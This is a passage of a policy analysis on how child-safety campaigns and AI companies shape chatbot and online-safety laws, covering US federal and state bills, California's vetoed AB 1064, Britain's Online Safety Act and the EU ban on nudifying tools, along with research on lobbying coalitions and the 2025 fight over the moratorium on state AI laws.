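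Two legislators had reservations about the method. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064, welcomed the alliance but said the legislature's role was unchanged. Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, the weaker chatbot law that Newsom signed, objected to putting the rules into the state constitution, where they would be much harder to revise. Padilla's objection is more relevant to the suspicion that OpenAI wanted a weak law, because even a good chatbot rule written in January 2026 might be poor within a few years, and a company that helped write it would be among those protected from changes.

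As in Yandle's theory, the moral group and the company wanted the same measure, and yearly audits would burden OpenAI less than a start-up. But child-safety advocates had their own reasons for wanting the audits, and Danny Weiss had regretted their loss from an earlier California bill. On the published terms, OpenAI gained public trust and a settled rule, and Common Sense Media gained much of what it had asked for.

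### Paying for the tests

The relationship became financial in May 2026, when Common Sense Media (2026) launched the Youth AI Safety Institute, whose funders include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest, as well as investors and the Walton Family Foundation. The institute will test the AI products that children use, publish the results and set standards for developers.

The organisation announced that the institute alone decides its standards and evaluations, has full editorial control over what it publishes, and excludes current employees and affiliates of funders and partner organisations from its advisory board. These rules should stop a funder from vetoing a bad result, but a funder could still end its support after one. The launch announcement names the funders but not the amounts they gave, so it doesn't show how much losing one would hurt the institute.

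Common Sense Media compares the institute to independent crash-test ratings for cars. Insurers fund the best-known private crash-test programme in the United States, and they pay less when cars are safer. The institute's funders include Anthropic and OpenAI, which are in the position of the carmakers. Both companies also compete with Meta, whose chatbot did badly in Common Sense Media's earlier tests and which is not among the funders announced in May. Common Sense Media has published critical assessments of ChatGPT and Claude before, which gives some reason for confidence in its independence. How the institute responds when it finds a serious fault in a funder's product will be a better test.

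### Six bills modelled on Oregon's law

Companies can also obtain favourable rules without a well-known ally. Pluribus News' *Teen harms fuel wave of laws targeting AI companions* counted six new state laws on companion chatbots by about May 2026, and bills in 33 states. In March, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho with a law that Oregon had just passed. The Oregon law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human and to prevent responses that prompt suicidal thoughts. The bills had the same structure as the law but differed from it in three ways.

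| Subject | What the six bills changed | What critics fear |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots inside other services | All but Georgia's exempt them | Meta and Google could avoid the rules for some of their most popular chatbots |
| Lawsuits | They limit when victims can sue, and the strictest leave enforcement to the attorney general | State lawyers may lack the staff or budget |
| Knowing a user's age | Hawaii's requires "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty", and Arizona's covers only minors with accounts | Companies could ignore users who are probably children |

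Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Google did not answer Transformer's questions about its part in the drafting. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". Similar wording in six states suggests a common source. Google is the obvious candidate because of its support, but the evidence does not show that it wrote the bills.

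A legislator could reasonably accept the narrower wording on what a company must know about users' ages for privacy reasons alone. Bagchi argued that even Hawaii's version could push companies into checking everyone's age or collecting too much data, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation has made a similar objection to other chatbot bills.

The exemption for chatbots inside other services is much harder to justify. A 14-year-old who talks to Meta AI within Instagram is in no less danger than one who opens a separate app. The exemption could free Meta AI from the duty, even though Common Sense Media had already documented the chatbot's failures in conversations about suicide.

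Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers, the moral and profiting parties, wanted the same law, but in Hawaii the two sides wanted different ones. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance was campaigning for an alternative to the bill that Google supported. He feared that legislators would pass Google's preferred bill and feel "they fixed the problem" while children stayed unprotected. Google needed a bill on the campaigners' issue, but it did not need their support.

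California saw a milder version of this in 2025. LexisNexis' *CA Policymakers Zero in on Chatbots* (2025) noted that technology groups preferred SB 243 to the more sweeping AB 1064, even though SB 243 let citizens sue. Avoiding lawsuits was evidently not their only priority.

The version of Utah's HB 286 that Fiefia introduced has the same thresholds, plans, reporting deadlines and penalties as the one the committee approved eight days later. The main change was a new account to pay for enforcement. Neither the frontier safety groups nor the companies had negotiated the removal of the clauses on children by the time the White House intervened.

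### What disclosure can settle

The bills in the Utah and Google cases need to be judged by their text, not their backers. Encode's donors lean left, but that has no bearing on whether companies should report dangerous incidents, and Google's support for a Hawaii bill does not make its wording on age wrong. Some critics did read the text. McCay pointed to what HB 286 contained beyond child safety, and Transformer's comparison found an exemption that would be objectionable whoever had proposed it.

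Disclosure shows legislators what to check in a bill. A legislator who knows that Google supports a chatbot bill can check how the bill treats chatbots inside a search engine, and one who knows that the Secure AI Project is concerned with catastrophe can check whether a child-safety bill protects children from small companies as well as large ones. Disclosure also helps people judge how much weight to give a poll or a group with a local-sounding name. The need extends beyond child-safety bills, because state legislators face far more lobbying than they can examine. In Vermont, 166 of the state's 482 registered lobbyists worked on a single data-privacy bill, its sponsor told the Associated Press.

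Hiding a donor makes it harder for a group to show that its views came before the money, even when its argument is sound. Mike Watson of the Capital Research Center, which investigates left-wing funding, sees nothing inherently wrong with conservative organisations taking liberal money, but thinks scepticism is fair when they start moving left as the money arrives. Transformer also found that Public First, an election group that supports AI safety, had spent on a Colorado congressional race through a committee focused on Latino voters. Transformer's article, *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC*, would worry any campaigner whom a safety group had asked for an endorsement.

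Moral advocacy groups have more to lose from such a discovery than frontier safety groups do. After the White House memo, ParentsRISE!, a group of bereaved parents, wrote to Utah's leaders in support of HB 286, calling the bill "the bare minimum". The parents could read in the bill that it also dealt with weapons and loss of control, but no public record showed who was paying the Secure AI Project to lobby for it.

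## Whether online safety laws reach AI risks beyond children

Utah's HB 286 would have covered frontier models because its drafters specifically included them. Most online safety laws began with social media or with companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. These laws protect adults or restrict dangerous models only where their general wording is broad enough. Supporters of joining child-safety coalitions are counting on some of that breadth, since they expect testing and audit duties written to protect children to be useful later against severe risks. The bills, including versions that legislators abandoned, are the best evidence on whether this happens.

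### The duty of care in the Kids Online Safety Act

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in February 2022, months after former Facebook employee Frances Haugen leaked the company's research on how Instagram affected teenagers. KOSA's main provision is a duty of care, which would legally require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent specified harms to their users. The current Senate text would make platforms "exercise reasonable care in the creation and implementation of any design feature", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026). The harms include eating disorders, compulsive use, depression and anxiety, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026).

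KOSA's duty would be much broader than the one in the Take It Down Act, which requires a platform to remove a picture only after someone complains about it. A company would have to think ahead about what its recommendation system or endless feed might do to a 14-year-old. Frontier safety groups want developers to think ahead in a similar way about what a model might do.

The duty protects only minors, and only from the listed harms. It also applies to a limited set of companies. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* quotes the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, describing them as social media, online video games, messaging apps and video streamers. A stand-alone chatbot such as ChatGPT fits none of those descriptions well. A chatbot inside a covered platform, such as Meta AI in Instagram, might count as one of the platform's design features,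 though a court would have to decide that.

The coalition supporting KOSA resembles the one behind the Take It Down Act. Common Sense Media, NCOSE, the American Academy of Pediatrics and groups of bereaved parents support it, and Microsoft, Snap, X and Apple have all endorsed it at some point. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union and the technology trade group NetChoice oppose it. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it.

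### The dispute over LGBTQ content

The first version of KOSA let state attorneys general enforce the duty of care. LGBTQ groups feared that a hostile attorney general would claim that material about being gay or transgender causes anxiety or depression, and that platforms would delete it to avoid a lawsuit. More than 90 organisations wrote to Congress opposing the bill in late 2022.

Some of KOSA's supporters gave the bill's critics reason to worry. In 2023 the Heritage Foundation posted that keeping trans content away from children protects them. A video also circulated in which Blackburn listed protecting children from "the transgender in this culture" among conservatives' priorities, shortly before she talked about KOSA. Her staff denied that the bill would target any community. When the Commerce Committee approved it that July, some members wanted more changes to address these concerns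 before a floor vote, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce Committee advances KOSA and COPPA* (2023).

In February 2024 the sponsors made the main changes, tying the duty to design features so that it depended less on the content of posts, and leaving its enforcement to the FTC alone. Several national LGBTQ organisations, including GLAAD and the Trevor Project, then dropped their opposition. A later version also barred officials from enforcing the bill based on a speaker's viewpoint. Some on the right feared political enforcement too. Students for Life Action, an anti-abortion group, had opposed the 2024 bill because it thought officials might treat anti-abortion speech as harmful to girls.

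The amendment giving the FTC sole charge of the duty reassured these groups and settled the dispute while a Democratic administration ran the agency. When the committee approved KOSA again in August 2026, Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, warned in *Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA* (2026) that the bill could be "weaponized against LGBTQ+ young people". He thought the FTC's recent actions against transgender young people increased the danger, which gave his side a reason to reopen the dispute.

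Extending a duty of care to AI in general would raise the same difficulty. Someone must decide what counts as harm, and KOSA retained support because it limited that person's discretion. Legislators would agree more easily on a duty limited to mass casualties, because they do not dispute that those are bad. This suggests that a frontier clause would work better as a separate, precisely worded duty than as an extension of KOSA's list.

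### The House package

The House passed its own package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act or KIDS Act, on 29 June 2026. The vote, under suspension of the rules, was 267 to 117, 11 more than the two-thirds majority it needed. One section shares KOSA's name but lacks its duty of care. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) disclaims any duty of care and requires "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" on four kinds of harm: threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs and gambling, and financial deception. Eating disorders, depression and compulsive use are not among the four, although a separate provision requires platforms to offer minors ways to limit features that encourage compulsive use.

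The House text requires a company to have a sensible policy and follow it, while under the Senate text a company could break the law by designing a product carelessly. An industry source told Roll Call that companies are more used to the House's standard and that the Senate's duty of care is less tested.

The child-safety movement split over this difference. Fifteen children's and medical groups wrote in support of the KIDS Act. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that NCOSE hosted a briefing against it, where law professor Mary Graw Leary argued that companies would use it to defend themselves in the lawsuits they were starting to lose. The Washington Times (2026) had reported in May that parent advocates were focusing on the Senate because they supported its version.

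The Congressional Research Service describes the House bill as a federal floor that would override a state law only where the two conflict and would expressly preserve laws that protect minors better. Even so, 44 state attorneys general warned that it might limit their powers, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez cited their warning when she voted against it, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). The bill would leave state AI laws in place, which matters more to frontier safety groups than anything it requires of companies.

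The bill's title on chatbots would require a company that knows, or should know, that a user is under 17 to tell the user that the chatbot is an AI system and to suggest a break after three hours of continuous use. The chatbot could not falsely claim to be a licensed professional. The company would also need reasonable policies on sexual exploitation, gambling and drugs, and would have to give details of a crisis hotline when a user raises suicide.

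Matthew Raine's testimony shows how little that last duty would add. He said ChatGPT gave Adam hotline details and then continued the conversation, and the House text does not require a chatbot to stop, alert anyone or avoid encouraging the user. It also exempts services whose chat function is incidental to their main purpose. Meta could argue that Meta AI is incidental to Instagram, much as it could have under the state bills Google supported.

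The bill requires yearly independent audits of social media platforms, but not of chatbot companies. Auditors would count the minors on a platform, record how long they spend there and describe its safeguards. They would have access to the company's systems, so a diligent auditor might learn a good deal, but the bill does not require them to test how a product behaves. For chatbots, the bill instead orders a four-year government study of their effects on minors' mental health.

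### The Senate's chatbot bills

On 5 August 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA and three bills on AI by voice vote. Cruz's CHATBOT Act goes further than the House on suicide. According to the committee, it would require companies to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from facilitating suicidal thoughts in minors, and to notify parents if a child on a family account is suicidal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation attacked the bill's family accounts. Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act would ban advertising to minors through chatbots and limit how long a chatbot keeps memories of a child. The committee removed the bill's right for individuals to sue, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). The third bill would order a study of AI toys and a plan from two agencies.

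A fifth measure, the SCREEN Act on pornography sites, won a 15-to-13 party-line vote but needs a second vote because too few senators were present.

None of the approved bills protects adults from AI or requires a company to test a model before release. The Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology and seven partner organisations complained that the package set no enforceable federal rules on AI transparency, discrimination or personal data for people of all ages (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*).

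The Commerce Committee also had a bill that would require audits, the SAFE KIDS Act, which John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had introduced in June. Companies would have to assess a chatbot's risks and build in safeguards before offering it to children, then undergo an independent child-safety audit every year and publish a summary. The bill would also bar chatbots from mimicking human emotion to isolate children or make them dependent, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). The committee did not take up the bill in August. The CHATBOT Act, which Curtis and Schiff also co-sponsor, advanced first, with parental controls but no audits. This may have been a matter of timing, since the SAFE KIDS Act was only six weeks old.

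The GUARD Act, which Josh Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, is the harshest of the group and would ban companion chatbots for minors. As introduced, it would also have made it a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it encouraged suicide or imminent violence. That offence protected users of any age, which brought it closer to a general AI safety rule than anything in the House package. But it applied only to what a chatbot says to its user, so it would not have covered a model that helped a willing user attack a power grid unless the help amounted to encouraging imminent violence.

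### Where the federal bills stand

By early December 2026 Congress had enacted none of these bills. Shortly before the recess for the midterm elections, Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass KOSA by unanimous consent, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026). Members in both chambers call the duty of care a red line. In the House, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, is pressing for a minimum age of 16 for social media, which neither chamber's bill contains. In June the White House offered to support KOSA in return for preemption of state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026), but the offer has not produced a law.

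Advocates have turned to the annual defence bill, whose Senate version includes the STOP CSAM Act. The act would let victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported that on 16 November Hawley and Dick Durbin added a companion bill to stop companies from forcing such cases into private arbitration. At a hearing the next day on the gaming platform Roblox, the law professor Myriam Gilles testified that letting victims sue achieves nothing if companies can divert their cases into arbitration. Her point would apply to any law that relied on lawsuits to make AI companies careful, including one protecting adults, but Hawley and Durbin's bill covers only harm to minors.

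Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in January 2027. Durbin is retiring then, so the bills on exploitation and arbitration would also need a new lead Democratic sponsor.

### California's AB 1064, from audits to a veto

California is a more complete test case than Congress because its legislature passed a child-safety bill with real testing duties and sent it to the governor. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill, AB 1064, in February 2025 as the Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act, and Common Sense Media was a sponsor. It covered AI products meant for children or likely to be used by them, so it would probably have applied to general chatbots.

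The original bill would have set up a state standards board to sort these products by level of risk, and would have prohibited those in the highest level. Developers would have had to register their products, assess the risks and submit to independent audits. The audits would have looked for dangers to children, but would not have checked a chatbot's knowledge of pathogens. Still, California would have had a regulator with technical staff, a register of AI products, and licensed or recognised auditors. A later legislature could have extended their work to other risks.

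Amendments during 2025 removed the board, the register and the audits. The bill the legislature passed in September dealt only with companion chatbots. It barred companies from offering children any chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of conduct such as encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, engaging in sexual conversation, offering unsupervised therapy, or putting flattery ahead of the child's safety. The attorney general could seek $25,000 per violation, and injured children could sue.

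A company would have needed to test its chatbot to know whether it met that standard, so the final bill still in effect required testing, though with no auditor or published results. In one way, the final bill was stricter than the original, because companies can fix the faults an audit finds but may be unable to comply with a ban on any chatbot foreseeably capable of a bad answer, given how language models work.

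Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025 for roughly that reason. He wrote that its restrictions were so broad that they might lead to "a total ban" on minors' use of these products, and he promised to work on a new bill in 2026. Industry lobbied heavily, so it is hard to know how much his stated reason influenced the veto. Taken at face value, his objection is to the wording of the final bill, and the first version would have been less open to it.

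On the same day he signed Steve Padilla's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026. The law requires companion chatbot companies to have and publish a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. They must also disclose that the chatbot is not human when a reasonable person might think it was. Both rules apply to users of every age. For users it knows to be minors, a company must also give a reminder every three hours and take measures against sexual content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

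SB 243 therefore gives adults more protection than the House's KIDS Act would, although campaigners regarded it as the weak alternative to AB 1064. Both children's bills lost a requirement for independent audits before they reached the governor. So did SB 53, a law from the same session on catastrophic risks from frontier developers, which Newsom signed two weeks before SB 243. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030.

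This counts against the idea that child safety makes audit requirements easier to enact. Legislators seem to have been as willing to drop audits from a bill about suicidal teenagers as from one about biological weapons. They may not always do so, and three months later OpenAI accepted yearly audits in its ballot measure with Common Sense Media. Meanwhile, California's rules on severe risks came from SB 53, which frontier safety groups had pursued separately.

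### Britain's Online Safety Act

Britain has gone furthest in imposing a general duty on online services. The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023 after years of campaigning by the children's charity NSPCC, the 5Rights Foundation, and bereaved parents such as Molly Russell's father, Ian. It applies to services on which users can see each other's content, to search engines and to pornography sites. These services must assess the risks they create and take proportionate steps to reduce them, and the regulator, Ofcom, can fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

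The law that child-safety campaigners won also protects adults through its duties on illegal content, such as fraud, terrorism and the sharing of intimate images without consent. An earlier draft would also have required the largest platforms to deal with material that was legal but harmful to adults. Ministers dropped this requirement, the most contested part of the draft, in November 2022 after free-speech objections, but kept the equivalent duties for children.

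In November 2024 Ofcom said that the Online Safety Act covered chatbots that users create and share with one another, chatbots that search the web, and tools that generate pornography. A chatbot that only talks to one person, the kind most teenagers use for company, could fall outside it. This gap limited Ofcom's response to the Grok scandal. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X over the undressed images that Grok had produced there, but said it could not investigate the creation of such images on xAI's separate Grok service. The following month Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced that the government would bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content.

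Ofcom had already acted indirectly against a "nudifying" site in November 2025, when it fined Itai Tech £50,000 for not having proper age checks. Age checks would not have stopped an adult from using the tool to make a fake nude image of a colleague. Ministers have since moved to ban the tools themselves through the Crime and Policing Bill.

The same bill has produced the clearest example of child-safety campaigners asking for tests on AI models. Making sexual images of children is a crime even for a researcher checking whether a model can make them. In November 2025 the government proposed letting approved testers, including developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes such images, examine models without breaking the law. The NSPCC welcomed the change but wanted developers to be required to test whether a model can make these images before releasing it. Frontier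 safety groups want a similar duty for capabilities related to weapons and cyberattacks.

### How age checks perform

British sites had to introduce "highly effective" age checks for pornography and some other harmful content by 25 July 2025. Proton VPN, which sells software that makes a user appear to be in another country, reported that its hourly sign-ups rose by more than 1,400% that day. According to Ofcom, the number of people in Britain using such apps each day rose from about 650,000 to a peak of over 1.4 million in August, then fell to about 900,000 by November. Visits to pornography sites fell by around a third.

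Those numbers don't show how many of the new VPN users were children. Many were probably adults who did not want to show ID to a pornography site. Some of the lost visits will also be from people whose VPNs made them appear to be outside Britain, and so dropped them from the British count. Still, VPN use settled well below its peak, and it seems likely that the checks kept out many children who would otherwise have easily come across pornography.

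Within days, people were also passing the chat service Discord's face scan by pointing their phones at a character in the video game Death Stranding. In October 2025 Discord disclosed that hackers had obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which they had sent to appeal decisions about their age. Civil-liberties groups had predicted that kind of breach.

American evidence suggests users also move to other sites. David Lang and colleagues compared searches in states with and without age-check laws for pornography. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, searches for the largest that did not comply rose by 48%, and searches for VPNs rose by 24%. This gives some support to Anton Leicht's warning that age gates send teenagers to less careful services, although search data do not record age and the study looked only at pornography. The same could happen with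 chatbots, since a teenager turned away from ChatGPT can find a companion app run by a company with no safety staff.

### The European Union's ban on nudifying tools

The European Union began with a general law on AI, the AI Act, passed in 2024. Since August 2025 the Act has required companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them behave in harmful ways, and to reduce what it calls "systemic risks". Those duties did not depend on a child-safety campaign. The Act had no explicit ban on tools that digitally undress people in images.

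The Commission's November 2025 package to simplify the AI Act did not mention AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. After the Grok scandal in January 2026, members of the European Parliament from several parties pressed for a ban, as did child-protection and women's-rights organisations. The Parliament's two lead negotiators on the package, Arba Kokalari of Sweden and Michael McNamara of Ireland, took up the demand, and the member states' governments wanted a similar ban. In May, Parliament and the governments agreed to prohibit, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent or sexual images of children.

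The ban covers tools made for the purpose and systems that companies put on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such use. A company that sells a general image generator will have to find out whether its safeguards protect adults as well as children. American federal law puts no comparable duty on the makers of these tools.

The same package postponed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. Campaigners against one vivid harm got a new prohibition in under six months, in a bill meant mainly to give companies more time to comply with other rules. They could add it to an existing general AI law. In the United States, frontier safety groups hope to do the reverse by adding general duties to a law on children, which no legislature described here has yet done.

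The last column of the table counts only duties to test an AI model or chatbot, so it leaves out the House bill's audits of social media platforms.

| Law or bill | Trigger | Duty | Covers adults? | Covers model testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KOSA, Senate version (not enacted) | Platform that minors use | Reasonable care in design | No | No |
| KIDS Act, chatbot title (passed House only) | Company knows or should know the user is under 17 | Disclosures, hotline details, policies on some harms | No | No |
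| CHATBOT Act (not enacted) | Minor uses a chatbot | Parental consent, reasonable efforts against suicidal and obscene content | No | No |
| SAFE KIDS Act (not enacted) | Chatbot offered to children | Risk assessment before release, yearly audit | No | Yes, for harm to children |
| GUARD Act, as introduced (not enacted) | Companion offered to minors, or chatbot that encourages suicide or violence | Ban on the first, criminal penalty for the second | Partly | No |
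| SB 243, California (in force) | Company runs a companion chatbot | Suicide protocol, disclosure, extra rules for minors | Partly | No |
| AB 1064, California, original version | AI product children are likely to use | Registration, risk assessment, independent audit | No | Yes, for harm to children |
| AB 1064, California, final version (vetoed) | Companion chatbot offered to a child | Must not be foreseeably capable of listed harms | No | Only by implication |
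| Online Safety Act, UK (in force) | Users share content, search or view pornography | Risk assessment and proportionate steps | Yes, for illegal content | No |
| AI Act ban on nudifying tools, EU (agreed May 2026) | AI system sold or used in the EU | No sexual images without consent, reasonable safeguards | Yes | Only by implication |

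## Whether allies against preemption stay allies for frontier rules

No American child-safety law yet requires a company to test its models for severe risks. Frontier safety groups that want such a rule need allies who will back it openly, and in 2025 they seemed to have plenty. More than 130 organisations, from NCOSE to Greenpeace USA, asked the Senate to drop the moratorium on state AI laws, and it did so by 99 votes to 1. Supporters of preemption have since tried an executive order, an offer of children's bills and a draft law on frontier models. In September 2026, frontier safety groups and their remaining allies asked the Senate for binding rules on the most advanced AI, but only 11 of the organisations that had opposed the moratorium signed the request.

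### Research on mixed coalitions

Robin Phinney's *Strange Bedfellows* (2017) examines how advocates for poor Americans lobbied before the 1996 welfare reform, which ended the federal guarantee of cash aid to poor families. Phinney found that these groups made up for their lack of money by working with very different partners, chosen issue by issue. The partners pooled their resources, and their agreement gave legislators information that one group's lobbying could not.

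The 1995 dispute over a welfare "family cap" resembles the moratorium fight. The cap would have denied extra money to a mother who had another child while on welfare, and both anti-abortion groups and liberal welfare advocates objected to it. Senators took it out of their bill that September. But welfare reform passed over the liberal groups' objections, and it left states free to adopt the cap.

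Geoffrey Lorenz tested a similar idea on a much larger scale, as he explains in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*. He took interest groups' public positions on more than 4,700 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014 and checked which bills committees took up. Committees were more likely to take up bills whose supporters came from many different industries and causes. Large coalitions tended to do worse than small ones, other things being equal, and supporters' campaign donations made no measurable difference. Lorenz's explanation is that a committee chair has little time and prefers bills that can survive later votes, and varied support is a useful sign that a bill can. He did not measure whether the bills became law.

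*When Diversity Works* (Junk, 2019) studied 122 coalitions lobbying on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. It counted a coalition as successful if it got the policy it preferred, whether by winning a change or stopping one. Diverse coalitions did significantly better than uniform ones on issues that attracted a lot of lobbying, but worse on issues that attracted less. Junk argues that policymakers are wary of deciding a hard-fought issue without broad support, and that outside pressure gives dissimilar partners a reason to tolerate each other. If the pattern holds in Washington, a mixed coalition would help a frontier safety group in a public fight over preemption but might hinder it in negotiating the details of an audit.

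Maraam Dwidar followed more than 20,000 organisations and 1,700 coalitions that campaigned for social, racial and economic justice. She writes in *Power to the Partners* (Stanford Social Innovation Review) that the successful coalitions combined members with different specialties and were organised so that members could learn from one another. *Can Low-Cost Advocacy Tactics Advance Legislation?* (Cohen, Struthers and colleagues, 2024) examines 1,914 climate-related bills in California's lower house. A bill was more likely to get through committee when a varied set of organisations had written letters supporting it, even after accounting for professional lobbying. The link was strongest where established organisations lobbied little or not at all.

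None of these studies compares blocking a law with passing one, but other research suggests that blocking is easier. AlterNet's *In-Depth Study Shows that the Primary Effect of Lobbyists Is to Block Change* describes a book about 98 lobbied issues, on which groups that wanted to change policy succeeded only 40% of the time over four years. Cohen and colleagues cite a study of more than 26,000 bills in Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, which found that bills were less likely to leave committee when at least half of the lobbyists opposed them. *Informational lobbying theory and effectiveness*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives 70% confidence that a dollar spent against a proposal does more than a dollar spent for one.

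A coalition's victory over the moratorium is weak evidence that it could pass a law on frontier models, probably because opponents need to stop a bill at only one stage.

The partners may also become less useful to each other over time. The Niskanen Center's *Counterproductive interest group polarization* describes how interest groups increasingly take positions outside their own field that match one party's. Legislators then learn less from seeing who supports a bill. A child-safety group's name on a letter is valuable to frontier safety groups partly because readers can't guess the group's party from it.

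### The fight over the moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's main tax and spending measure. They used reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority. The House passed the bill before most opponents had noticed the ban. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, said afterwards that she would have voted against the bill if she had known about the ban.

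The people who then opposed the ban included the senators Bernie Sanders and Ed Markey on the left, union leaders, religious conservatives and Steve Bannon. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas who had been a teacher and school counsellor for more than 20 years, told Woolf that the ban would undo a law her legislature had just passed to protect children from AI. The Texas legislature meets every two years, so it could not have replaced the law until 2027. Paxton wrote an open letter urging the Senate to remove the ban. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and formerly Trump's press secretary, sent congressional leaders another letter, signed by 16 other Republican governors. They supported the bill and Trump's aim of AI dominance but not a provision that took away states' power to protect their citizens.

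Ted Cruz, who was leading the effort to keep the moratorium, tried to win over Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. At the end of June they released a compromise that shortened the moratorium from ten years to five and listed exemptions for child-safety laws and other general laws. States that wanted a share of $500 million for AI infrastructure would have to accept the moratorium.

On 30 June the coalition of more than 130 organisations, led by Common Sense Media, Encode, the Young People's Alliance and ARI, replied in a letter to the Senate. It argued that the child-safety exemption was close to worthless because it did not cover any law that placed an "undue" or "disproportionate" burden on AI systems. A law about chatbots burdens them by design, so companies could challenge nearly every such law in court. The coalition also argued that the text failed to protect the ELVIS Act, a Tennessee law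 against the unauthorised copying of artists' voices and likenesses, and warned that temporary federal bans tend to become permanent.

Bannon and others also contacted Blackburn's office in anger. She abandoned the compromise a day after agreeing to it. At about 1 a.m. on 1 July, she and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, proposed removing the moratorium altogether. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, told Woolf that by then everyone had realised "the votes weren't there".

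The 99–1 result makes the fight look more one-sided than it was. Cruz voted to remove the ban he had been defending, and many other Republicans probably voted the same way because it had already failed. Republicans held 53 seats, and according to Woolf, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson had rebelled before Blackburn did. If they were the only ones, and all the Democrats voted against the ban, Blackburn's vote decided the outcome.

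### What the moral advocacy groups added

Democrats already opposed the moratorium, so the coalition was valuable for the Republicans it could win over. The governors could speak for the states, and Bannon could threaten senators with the anger of Trump's supporters. Unions and consumer groups had little influence over a senator like Blackburn, and frontier safety groups had even less.

The moral advocacy groups had the standing to tell senators that children would not be safe. Cruz and Blackburn evidently saw child safety as the objection they most needed to answer, because they wrote it into the exemptions. ARI, an AI policy group, made the legal argument that the exemption was hollow. But a senator who wanted to say that the compromise protected children would have found it much harder to contradict Common Sense Media, NCOSE and several groups founded by bereaved parents than ARI.

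It is impossible to tell how much difference this made, because Blackburn came under pressure from several directions within about a day. Bannon objected to giving technology companies years without regulation, and his objection hardly depended on the children's groups. Tennessee's music industry had its own reasons. At most, the evidence supports the conclusion that the moral advocacy groups stopped the compromise from working as intended, which left Blackburn without a reason to give for supporting it.

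The moratorium's defeat mattered more to frontier safety groups than a defensive win usually does. Less than three months later, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, and New York and Illinois have since adopted frontier laws of their own. The moratorium could have made all three unenforceable. By preserving the states' power to legislate, the 2025 coalition helped produce rules on severe risks, although most of its members were focused on other issues.

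### The executive order

In the autumn of 2025, supporters of preemption tried to attach it to bills that Congress had to pass, including the annual defence bill, but every attempt failed. Leicht reported in *The Night Before Preemption*, written in late November, that the industry's super PAC, Leading the Future, was putting $10 million into a three-week campaign, against a coalition that ranged from Bannon to the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt.

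NCOSE faced a harder choice that December than it had in the summer. Early in the month, House members brought forward 19 bills on children's online safety, and by NCOSE's count 11 of them would have overridden state laws on the same subject. NCOSE had spent years asking Congress to take up this cause, but it campaigned against the 11 bills, telling supporters that passing even one would undo what the states had achieved. Opposing preemption therefore meant opposing federal bills it might otherwise have supported, although the state laws it was protecting concerned children and not frontier models.

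On 11 December Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so this one put pressure on states instead. It gave officials 90 days to identify state AI laws they considered "onerous" and set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over them. It also made some of the $42 billion in federal funding for rural broadband conditional on states backing away from AI regulation.

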